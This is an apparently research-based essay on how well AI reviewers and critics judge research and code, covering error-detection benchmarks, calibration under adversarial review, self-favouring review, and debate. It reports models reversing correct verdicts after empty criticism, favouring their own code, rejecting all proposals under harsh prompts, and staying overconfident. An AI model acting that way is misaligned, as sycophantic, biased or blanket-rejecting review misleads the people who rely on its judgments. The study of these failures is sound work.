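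Instructions also mattered a great deal, though less than the choice of model. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence prompt and 61% with detailed instructions. With the short prompt, it never wrote a script to check a calculation. Even with the detailed instructions, it never fetched a cited paper, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues that has to retrieve the cited papers, caught 47%. Critics evidently don't always use the tools they are given, which is a good argument for fixed requirements. FALCA, for example, requires its Falsifier to open authoritative pages before it rejects an answer.

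Price is a poor guide to quality. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used a benchmark of 100 planted errors. The commercial service Refine cost $8.77 per error caught, while the leading general models cost about four cents, though Refine seemed to add something they lacked.

### What the best reviewers still miss

*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, found 77.4% of the issues, but it found every known issue in only 46% of the papers. Missed issues matter less when the critic's job is to reject bad papers, because finding one serious flaw is enough. But many pipelines repair whatever the critic finds and then treat the paper as clean. After one such round with GPT-6 Astra, 54% of these papers would still contain a known issue.

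Overclaiming was the hardest kind of issue to find. The average model found 35% of the passages in which the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. The only serious issue that all eleven models missed was also a prose claim. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found a similar weakness in Reviewer3, a commercial tool that caught only 10% of planted reasoning errors, though it makes only a few high-priority comments. Missed overclaims are a problem for research pipelines because readers mostly see the prose.

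Errors in calculations are much easier to find. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 caught between 95% and 100% of the planted errors, whether large or small. GPT-6 Luna caught fewer errors when it saw the full worksheet (89.5% of 143) than when it saw only the final answer (98.6% of the same 143). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol likewise accepted two worksheets that used the wrong reference temperature, but rejected the same calculations when they saw only the result.

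More information made these models worse at checking, probably because a plausible derivation is easier to follow than to question. These results suggest that AlphaLab takes a sensible precaution by hiding the builder's reasoning from its critic. The critic may do even better if it works out its own answer before reading the proposer's.

Some flaws, such as a faulty sensor or a mislabelled dataset, may leave no trace in a paper. SPOT left out errors that a reader could find only with outside data, code or other papers, and a planted error has to leave some trace in the text. Suppose a critic passes 90% of true conclusions and catches 99% of visible flaws. If every flaw is visible, its approval raises the probability that a conclusion is true from 30% to 97%. If one false conclusion in ten has an invisible flaw, approval raises it only to 78%. At this level of recall, nearly all of the remaining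 risk comes from flaws the benchmark never tested, so a higher benchmark score would make the critic's approval only slightly stronger evidence.

### False alarms and the value of an objection

A pipeline that fails a paper for any flag will fail almost every paper if its reviewer is strict. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judging panel found only 2.8% of them clearly false. Most papers evidently have some real or arguable defects, so the pipeline has to decide which flags are serious. This is another weak point, because GPT-6 Astra described only 42% of the issues in the *K2-Horizon* test exactly right.

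Objections to the papers' mathematics were the least reliable. The panel judged false 30% of the leading systems' mathematics flags on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers, compared with 3% of their flags about general issues. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that 20 leading models fell short of expert agreement when grading proofs.

Yet *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports a better experience. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in familiar areas. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real, including one in Castillo-Ramirez's own work. This is some evidence of precision when the user is careful, but it doesn't measure recall, because the AI may have missed mistakes in the other papers.

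A larger audit went less well. Its organisers used Claude Opus 5.5 to read 659 astrophysics papers in detail and announced 872 "major errors". *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of them. The first concerned a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey thought that the wording was perhaps generous but that evidence supported it, and that the AI's "correction" relied too heavily on one calibration that the field generally avoids. He checked too few to estimate an error rate for the whole list, but quoting 872 as a count of errors treats the AI's unverified objections as findings.

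Authors who tried Google's tool before submitting to two computer science conferences also gave mixed reports. More than 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, and 35% of respondents at one conference said it had found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. But only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate inaccurate feedback because they know their own work well enough to discard bad objections quickly, but a proposer agent that accepts every objection would damage sound conclusions.

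One study, *Beyond fabrication* (2026), comes close to measuring both rates on the output of research agents. It tests whether each number reported in agent-written papers can be traced to the right source. Of 129 claims, 94 (73%) were traceable. A simple check that the number appears *somewhere* passed all 94, but it also passed 33 of the other 35, so passing it raised the probability that a claim was traceable only from 73% to 74%. A pipeline could therefore report truthfully that every number had been checked this way, even though the check provided almost no evidence that the numbers were traceable.

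A language model acting as verifier did better, though it still accepted 19 of 53 untraceable claims (36%). When the model and a separate record-matching checker both accepted a claim, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. These counts imply that the joint check passes 54% of traceable claims and about 3% of untraceable ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is traceable by roughly 19. That estimate is very imprecise because it depends on a single false acceptance, but even a much lower figure would make this one of the more informative checks described so far. However, the joint check fails to certify almost half of the traceable claims.

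### Judging a study before anyone runs it

Critics can save the most work at the start, when rejecting a bad design avoids the whole experiment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested critics at this stage on 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. Each proposal includes the paper's hypothesis and planned experiments but not its results. Conference reviewers had scored each paper's soundness, and the benchmark used only papers with clearly high scores (641) or clearly low ones (458).

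Twelve models judged each proposal under a standard prompt, and again under a harsher one that told them to assume low soundness unless the idea and design were clearly strong. The table shows the average and the results for three of the models. The last two columns apply the odds formula to a proposal with a 30% chance of being sound.

| Model and prompt | Sound proposals passed | Flawed proposals passed | Probability after a pass | Probability after a rejection |
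|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 35% | 12% |
| Average, harsh | 36.2% | 19.9% | 44% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, standard | 99.4% | 98.0% | 30% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 47% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4, harsh | 0% | 0% | No proposal passes | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 37% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, harsh | 66.4% | 27.8% | 51% | 17% |

Harsher instructions mostly replaced false approvals, which fell from 74% to 20%, with false rejections, which rose from 8% to 64%. Averaging the share of sound proposals passed and the share of flawed ones rejected gives the models a score of 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the harsh one, while a coin toss would score 50%. On average, the models' verdicts shifted uniformly, as Critic A's output did, becoming more negative without getting better at separating good proposals from bad ones.

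The harsh prompt made passes rarer and therefore more informative, but it made rejections less informative. GPT-5.4 was the extreme case. It was the best judge under the standard prompt but rejected all 1,099 proposals when told to be strict. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 63% to 69% on the same average. A designer can't know whether a harsh prompt will make a critic better or worse without testing the prompt on proposals of known quality.

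One objection to *SoundnessBench* is that the conference reviewers had read the complete papers, so their scores may reflect results that the models never saw. To address this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the full papers. The models still passed 65% of those that the researchers called unsound. Errors in the labels would make any judge look worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, so the most reliable figures are for proposals on which the researchers and conference reviewers agreed. For these, a pass under the standard prompt would raise the chance that a proposal is sound from 30% to 38%, slightly better than the 35% in the table.

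The models do detect glaring faults. When the team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But even an agent that retrieved related papers still approved about two-thirds of the flawed proposals at its most balanced setting. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. However, the high detection rates in other recent benchmarks come mostly from finding definite errors in finished papers, which is a different task from judging whether a planned experiment can support its conclusion.

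Even if models got better at telling flawed work from sound work, they would still need to state accurate probabilities. On REFUTE, a flaw-finding benchmark published by bgpt.pro (unrelated to the programming test of the same name), GPT-6.2 was the best of the models at telling flawed work from sound work but the worst at giving probabilities that fit the outcomes. This result deserves limited weight because it comes from a vendor's own test with at most 74 probability answers per model, but it is a clear example of a critic whose ranking would be more useful than its percentages.

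### Choosing what to test

In all of these tests, the reviewer reads existing material. A critic like FALCA's Falsifier must also decide what evidence to look for, and language models have a weakness in making that decision that psychologists first measured in people.

In 1960, Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increased. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8-10-12 will hear "yes", as they will for every other example of that guess. Testing 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a "yes" and expose the mistake. Six people announced the right rule on their first try, and 21 eventually found it.

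Wason measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted a person's current guess by the number that fitted it, so a lower ratio means more bias. The ratio was 1.79 for people who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of this task. A model received three numbers that fitted several plausible rules, then alternated between guessing the rule and proposing a test, for up to 45 turns. Another model translated each guess into a short program so that software could check whether the proposed test fitted it. Each model played 80 games per condition. The paper counts eleven models, although three of these are the same model with its reasoning mode switched on and off.

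All eleven models preferred tests that fitted their guess. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models with less bias toward confirming tests tended to succeed more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people. "Think in opposites" told the model to pick a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. "Dual goal" asked it to find two rules, the hidden rule and its complement, so any set of numbers that breaks one rule fits the other. They report that these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

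Those averages match the six runs in reasoning mode. Across all eleven runs, success rose from about 32% to 39%. In the five runs without reasoning, the dual-goal instruction reduced success from 19% to 13%, while thinking in opposites raised it to 25%. So the prompt helped most when the model could reason about how to apply it.

Reduced bias may not explain the whole improvement. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so it found more rules while testing in a more one-sided way. The instructions also made most of the reasoning models write more before each move, and Qwen3-8B wrote nearly twice as much under the dual-goal version. Some of the gain could come from this extra reasoning. Experiments on devil's advocates have a similar confound.

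In a well-known 1987 critique of this measure, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing examples that fit one's own guess need not be a sign of bias, because such tests can also falsify the guess. Suppose the guess is "any increasing numbers" but the real rule is "even numbers going up by two". Testing 1-5-9, which fits the guess, gets a "no" and refutes it. Confirming tests fail in Wason's task because the real rule is broader than most people's guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but keep Wason's measure because their hidden rules are generally broad too.

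Research conclusions can be too narrow or too broad. If a pipeline concludes that a drug works only in women, a critic has to look at men to find out that the claim is too narrow. If it concludes that the drug works in everyone, the critic should look at more groups in which the claim predicts success, because a single failure would refute it. This second search is the right way to expose an overclaim, which models reviewing finished papers were most likely to miss, even though it would count as confirmation bias by Wason's measure. The instruction to "look for disconfirming evidence" is therefore incomplete. Heuer's idea of diagnostic evidence is more useful here because it points the critic to tests for which the conclusion and its rivals predict different results.

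## How an adversarial review changes an agent's confidence

In *SoundnessBench*, harsher instructions made most models reject more proposals without improving their judgment. The benchmark recorded only verdicts, but in February 2026 Kaddour and colleagues made a similar comparison using probabilities. Their results therefore show how much a critical review changes an agent's confidence and whether it does so in the right cases.

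Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs in which the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. A patch (the set of code changes) counted as successful if it passed automated tests. Other agents with read-only access estimated the probability of success. Each ran on the same model as the agent it was assessing.

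The first estimate came before the work began, from an agent that saw only the task and the existing code. Others came a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Once the patch was finished, an ordinary reviewer estimated the probability that it was correct. A separate adversarial reviewer was prompted to find problems in the same patch, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate.

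### What the bug-finding prompt changed

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, adversarial review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, ordinary → adversarial | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score, ordinary → adversarial | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
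| AUROC, ordinary → adversarial | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Fall in confidence on working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in confidence on failing patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| p for the difference between the two falls | .70 | .18 | .09 |

Adversarial review improved calibration for all three models, and the share of failing patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. But the reviewers were still overconfident by 20 to 40 percentage points. Estimating 50% for every patch would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any reviewer's score in the table.

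An adversarial review cost $0.52 on average and took 23 steps, compared with $0.23 and 13 steps for an ordinary review. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reviewer spending more steps. The experiments on devil's advocates have the same confound.

One of the paper's cases shows the prompt working as intended. The task was to make a book identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the software fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the software handled similar identifiers, and was 85% confident in the patch. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the output, would still omit the field. Its confidence was 25%, and the patch failed.

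In another case, an ordinary reviewer was 92% confident in a patch that failed. The adversarial reviewer raised minor concerns, decided they didn't affect the main use, and was still 85% confident. These cases were hand-picked, so they can't show which outcome is typical.

### Separating a uniform shift from real information

The last three rows of the table show Kaddour and colleagues' test for a uniform shift, which compares the average fall in confidence on working patches with the average fall on failing ones.

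For GPT, the two averages were almost identical, at 11 and 12 points. The adversarial reviewer was less confident about everything, much like Critic A, and its AUROC did not improve and may have fallen.

A pipeline can get that kind of pessimism more cheaply. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction, to GPT's ordinary reviews. It takes the original estimate *s* and returns

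recalibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s))

where *a* and *b* are the values that best fit a set of past estimates with known outcomes. If the original estimates say little about which patches work, *b* comes out near zero and the formula returns almost the same number every time. For GPT, that number would be close to 35%, the overall success rate.

This brought ECE down to 0.01, against 0.30 for adversarial review, though giving the overall success rate as the estimate for every task would also have scored well. Kaddour and colleagues also don't mention fitting the curve on separate tasks, and if they used the same tasks for fitting and testing, 0.01 is somewhat too low. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports an extreme case of low ECE with almost no ability to tell successes from failures. Recalibrating the probabilities that a small coding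 model assigned to its own words gave an ECE of 0.002 on Python tasks, but an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Still, recalibration is the right baseline for adversarial review. It doesn't change the ranking of the patches (as long as *b* is positive), so GPT's recalibrated ordinary reviews would keep their AUROC of 0.58. They would be better calibrated than the adversarial reviews, rank patches no worse, and cost less than half as much. But recalibration requires known outcomes for a good number of past conclusions, and a pipeline that produces novel findings may not have them.

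Gemini and Claude look more like Critic B. Gemini's confidence fell 13 points more on failing patches than on working ones, and Claude's fell 8 points more. Recalibration can't produce this difference, because it doesn't involve examining the patch. But neither difference is statistically significant, and only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's worked, so the averages for working patches are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's adversarial AUROC runs from 0.51 to 0.76, so the reviewer could be anywhere from nearly useless to fairly good. It seems more likely than not that the bug-finding prompt gave Claude some real information, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

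### Doubt in the middle of a task

The mid-task estimates are a good test of how far ECE can mislead. The agents' average confidence fell steadily as they worked. Claude's fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and find it uninformative, because confidence fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 after the first checkpoint.

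Yet these doubts produced some of the lowest ECEs in the study. GPT's ECE was 0.19 three quarters of the way through and Claude's was 0.19 at the halfway point, both better than after adversarial review. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A designer who chose a method by its ECE would therefore pick a drop in confidence that is almost unrelated to whether the patch works.

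The drop may also depend on the set-up. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks.

For all three models, estimates made before any work began ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch did. The differences are small enough to be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch anchors the reviewer, as visible working seemed to do in *MedPhysBench*. For GPT and Claude, taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave the best ranking (AUROC 0.68 and 0.65, respectively) but also the worst overconfidence of any method.

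### When several models agree

A pipeline could also ask several models and trust them when they agree. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction (above or below 50%) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With adversarial reviews, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were correct on 38% of those.

Kaddour and colleagues describe this as productive disagreement, but some of the improvement comes from pessimism alone. The 13% is lower than any model's success rate, which suggests that an agreement counted as correct only if it was right about all three models' patches. If the models succeeded independently, all three would succeed on 2% of the tasks and all three would fail on 37%. Their results are surely correlated, but a unanimous "fail" would still be a much safer guess than a unanimous "pass". The comparison also changes both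 the adversarial review and the timing, since one set of predictions was made before the patch existed and the other after it. Even under adversarial review, most of the agreements were wrong.

Adversarial instructions don't reliably prevent a false consensus either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, all agreed that they had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

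### Models reviewing their own work

The reviewers in this experiment assessed patches written by their own model, so favouritism might explain their overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches worked more often in the main experiment, which may explain part of both gaps. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

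Some models can be much more lenient toward their own code than toward other models' code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code in matched pairs, with one wrong implementation and one correct one. Three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. They also rejected 14–34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45–61% of other models'.

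The shift-or-signal test also applies to self-review. A GPT reviewer accepted its own code more often than another model's, by 30 to 36 percentage points when the code was wrong and by 27 to 31 points when it was correct. Self-review therefore made the reviewer more lenient whether or not the code was correct. It accepted correct and wrong code at similar rates, whoever had written it. If a pipeline had GPT review another model's code instead of its own, it would get far more objections, but those objections would be hardly any better at identifying the wrong code.

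A model's belief about who took an action may by itself affect how it rates that action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it than when the identical action is described neutrally.

Other studies find little favouritism, or trace it to something else. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but two other models comparing the same code also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of Claude's extra preference came from favouring documented code, and no significant preference remained after the researchers standardised the style. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) notes that the bias is clearest when models rate the quality of free-form text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no sign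 that models favour their own writing, and cites a comparison of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down.

When AI agents review AI-written research papers, a reviewer's strictness seems to affect the scores more than whether it wrote the paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents scored one another's papers, and the average scores of the strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points. The most lenient reviewer, Kimi Code, did not give its own papers its highest scores. Neither the size nor the direction of a reviewer's bias carries over from one model to another, so a pipeline's designers need to measure the bias of their own critic.

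### How the proposer responds to criticism

In the setups described so far, the critic states the probability. In many pipelines, the proposer instead reads the criticism and revises its own estimate, which can also introduce a uniform shift. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the test by Kaddour and colleagues. Five Gemini models judged whether code patches met each of their requirements, received a complaint that named no specific fault, and judged again.

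Over 10,323 such checks, confidence fell by about the same amount on requirements the code met as on those it failed. The strongest models lost more confidence on the requirements the code met. On 12.2% of the requirements the code met, the agent reversed its correct verdict. A complaint without content doesn't help a model tell correct code from incorrect code, so an equal fall is unsurprising. It is more worrying that confidence fell at all, because a pipeline that always runs a critic will always produce a complaint.

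Bui's remedy is to have the agent record its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence *before* it reads the criticism. The agent then follows a rule to keep well-supported claims unless the criticism identifies a specific fault and a check confirms it. In a test on reports and calculations, agents without the record spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts after mistaken criticism, while agents with it spoiled 9. Agents with the record still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without it. Writing the record after reading the criticism hardly helped, with 34 sound drafts spoiled. A plain instruction to stand firm unless there was new evidence also worked well in several of Bui's tests, so the record isn't responsible for all of the gain.

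An earlier experiment suggests why proposers can be both stubborn and easily shaken. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them what another model had answered and how accurate it was. They compared the change in confidence with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model is 75% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

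(.75 × .30) / (.75 × .30 + .25 × .70) = .56

or by 19 points. In the main model they tested, Google's small Gemma 3 12B, confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as the theorem required after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far as it should have risen after supporting advice.

Seeing its own earlier answer had the opposite effect, raising Gemma's confidence by about 21 points. When Gemma could see its answer and the advice opposed it, the two errors largely cancelled, leaving it slightly overconfident. When the answer was hidden, Gemma was underconfident by 30 points. This complicates the earlier suggestion to take the final estimate from a fresh agent that hasn't seen the proposer's rebuttal. A fresh agent has no earlier answer to favor, but it may give the critique too much weight, so its estimates also need checking against known outcomes.

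### Newer ways to get a better estimate

No one seems to have directly replicated the adversarial review with the stronger models released since, but several newer studies confirm that agents' stated confidence is too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds overconfidence in all three methods it tests, and concludes that the scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

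King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, propose a more structured review. A model breaks the claim "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims that must all hold, attaches evidence from the agent's log to each, estimates the probability of each separately and multiplies the estimates. Three claims at 90%, 80% and 90% give 65%. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the estimates, expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of office-software tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.24. This improvement is unsurprising, because multiplying the estimates always lowers the total.

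AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, is more informative than calibration, and the results again depended on the model. The procedure gave GPT-5.6 Sol new information about whether it had succeeded, raising its AUROC on all three benchmarks, including from 0.50 to 0.67 on the office tasks. The smaller Qwen-3.8 27B became much better calibrated, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on one benchmark and barely changed on the others, which suggests that the procedure mostly lowered its confidence.

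Bui tried a simpler self-check, in which a model lists the claims its answer depends on and re-examines the weakest before submitting. On hard exam questions, this raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points and cut overconfidence by 11 to 21 points. But the prompt also told models to multiply the claims' probabilities and cap the result, which would lower confidence even if the re-examination found no problems. All four models still had Brier scores worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always giving 50% confidence.

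Models contain information about their own success that their stated estimates leave out. Mammen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small coding models, recorded as they chose each action. It predicted success with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state confidence that matched the final outcome of its tasks. On a simulated shopping site, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. On two text-based games it reached about 0.7, but a formula that used only the step number and output length did better. The trained agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail and was weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Like Platt scaling, both methods need many examples with known outcomes.

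### From code to research conclusions

There is less evidence about research claims than about code, and it is discouraging. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex repeatedly answer yes-or-no research questions from 11 datasets, with small, reasonable variations between runs. A supervising agent read each analysis and its code, and predicted how often a repeat would give a stronger "yes". Its predictions correlated only moderately with the actual results (.34), and only weakly (.18) when the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. This tests whether an agent can predict how stable a conclusion is, and a stable conclusion can still be false. But a reviewer that can't predict whether a result would hold under a slightly different analysis is unlikely to give a trustworthy probability that the result is true.

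The success rates matter as much as the kind of task. Only 22% to 35% of the patches worked, so almost any pessimism would have improved calibration. Suppose 80% had worked, but the average estimates for working and failing patches, and the amounts by which adversarial review lowered them, had stayed the same. Ordinary reviews would then have underestimated the success rate by 7 points for GPT, 3 for Gemini and 19 for Claude, and adversarial reviews by about 18, 11 and 29 points. GPT's adversarial reviews would have brought no benefit, while Claude's might still have ranked the patches better. Platt scaling would do worse still if nobody refitted it, because a curve fitted where 35% of patches work would keep returning estimates of about 35%.

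In practice, reviewers may not start from the same estimates. In King and colleagues' tests, simply asking GPT-5.6 Sol for its confidence gave an ECE of 0.20 on a benchmark where 73% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.58 where 39% succeeded. In one version of the question, Qwen gave more than 90% confidence to most attempts on every benchmark, whatever the success rate. If a reviewer starts at 93%, a uniform cut of 12 points still brings average confidence closer to the share of conclusions that are true, as long as that share is below 87%. Extra pessimism may therefore remain useful for calibration at quite high success rates, though a known success rate would allow a more accurate correction with no extra work.

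Acting on the pessimism is riskier. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on hardware designs, finds that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs, and that weaker reviewers sometimes cite defects that don't exist. More elaborate prompts may not help, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that requiring explanations and suggested corrections led to more misjudgments.

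If 80 of a pipeline's 100 conclusions were true and its critic judged them the way the GPT reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* judged other models' code, the critic would reject 36 to 49 true conclusions and 10 to 13 false ones. Nearly four in five of the rejected conclusions would be true, about the same proportion as if the pipeline had rejected conclusions at random.

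## What happens to confidence when agents debate

In a debate, each agent both proposes an answer and criticizes the others' answers, whereas a reviewer judges a piece of work once. Two or more agents usually answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise or restate their own, often stating how confident they are. After a few rounds, the pipeline selects an answer by vote, by a judge's decision, or by taking the one the agents have converged on.

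A good objection may make a debater less confident in a bad answer. But the debater also keeps defending its own side, which can make it more confident in that answer.

### Both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy motions. Each pair of models wrote opening speeches at the same time, then rebuttals, then closing speeches. After each speech, a model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. There were 60 debates between different models and 60 in each of three set-ups where a model faced a copy of itself.

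| Set-up | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Same, with bets visible to the opponent | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies, told that the chance of winning was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

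Exactly one side wins each debate, so debaters' estimates of their own chance of winning should average 50%. When different models debated each other, their estimates averaged 73% before they saw any opposing argument and 83% at the end. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident at the start, averaging 65%, but their estimates varied far more.

Prasad and Nguyen slightly overstate the case when they call it a logical impossibility for both sides to be above 75%. Each debater placed its bet knowing its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so two reasonable estimates could add up to more than 100% in a single debate, though not on average. Even if one side was above 75% in each of the other 38.3% of debates and always won, the estimates above 75% would have been right only 62% of the time.

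The rise in confidence is itself an error, because a debater that could predict it would end more confident should have started more confident. The clearest case is the last row of the table, where models began at the correct confidence level and still rose by seven points. Most of that rise came with the rebuttal, and the final increase of 1.3 points could be chance.

Bolstering may be one cause, since a debater spends every round writing reasons why it is right. A result from Prasad and Nguyen supports this. When they told each model to think through both why it would win and why its opponent could, confidence rose only three points, from 67% to 70%. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when the opponent was really a copy of the model, cut the rise to about seven points.

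These debaters were rating their chance of winning, not whether a claim was true. A lawyer can expect to win a case that looks weak on the facts. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, and a policy motion has no correct answer to check. The verdicts were also unreliable, because the AI jurors disagreed with one another, sometimes contradicted themselves, and picked the Opposition about 70% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the debaters were overconfident on average, but it can't show whether the more confident debaters won more often. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

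### Confidence in an answer that can be checked

Questions with known answers avoid most of these problems. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents' confidence rose during deliberation by 5.5 points when the final answer was correct and by 10.5 points when it was wrong. The wrong answers ended with almost 90% confidence. A useful critic would lower confidence mostly on wrong answers. Confidence in the correct answers may have risen less partly because it was already higher and had less room to rise. But agents also became more confident after changing their answer, even when the new answer was wrong.

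*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) includes a control group that many debate studies lack. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered hard maths and multiple-choice questions over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers before revising its own. In the solo condition, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own earlier answer. Both conditions ended in a vote. The confidence gap in the table is the average confidence of agents that were right minus that of agents that were wrong.

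| Model and test | Average agent correct, solo → debate | Team vote correct, solo → debate | Confidence gap in points, solo → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 54% → 56% | 61% → 59% | 3.4 → 2.4 |
| Llama, maths | 32% → 37% | 41% → 39% | 9.3 → 7.4 |
| Ministral, maths | 37% → 14% | 48% → 21% | 5.9 → 1.9 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 62% → 60% | 67% → 61% | 4.2 → 1.4 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 42% → 44% | 48% → 45% | 3.1 → 1.5 |
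| Ministral, multiple choice | 64% → 59% | 65% → 62% | 2.5 → 0.5 |

Agents were overconfident by 31 to 84 points across the two conditions. Debate increased this overconfidence in three of the six comparisons and slightly reduced it in the other three. The confidence gap shrank in all six, so after a debate an agent's confidence was an even weaker indicator of whether its answer was right.

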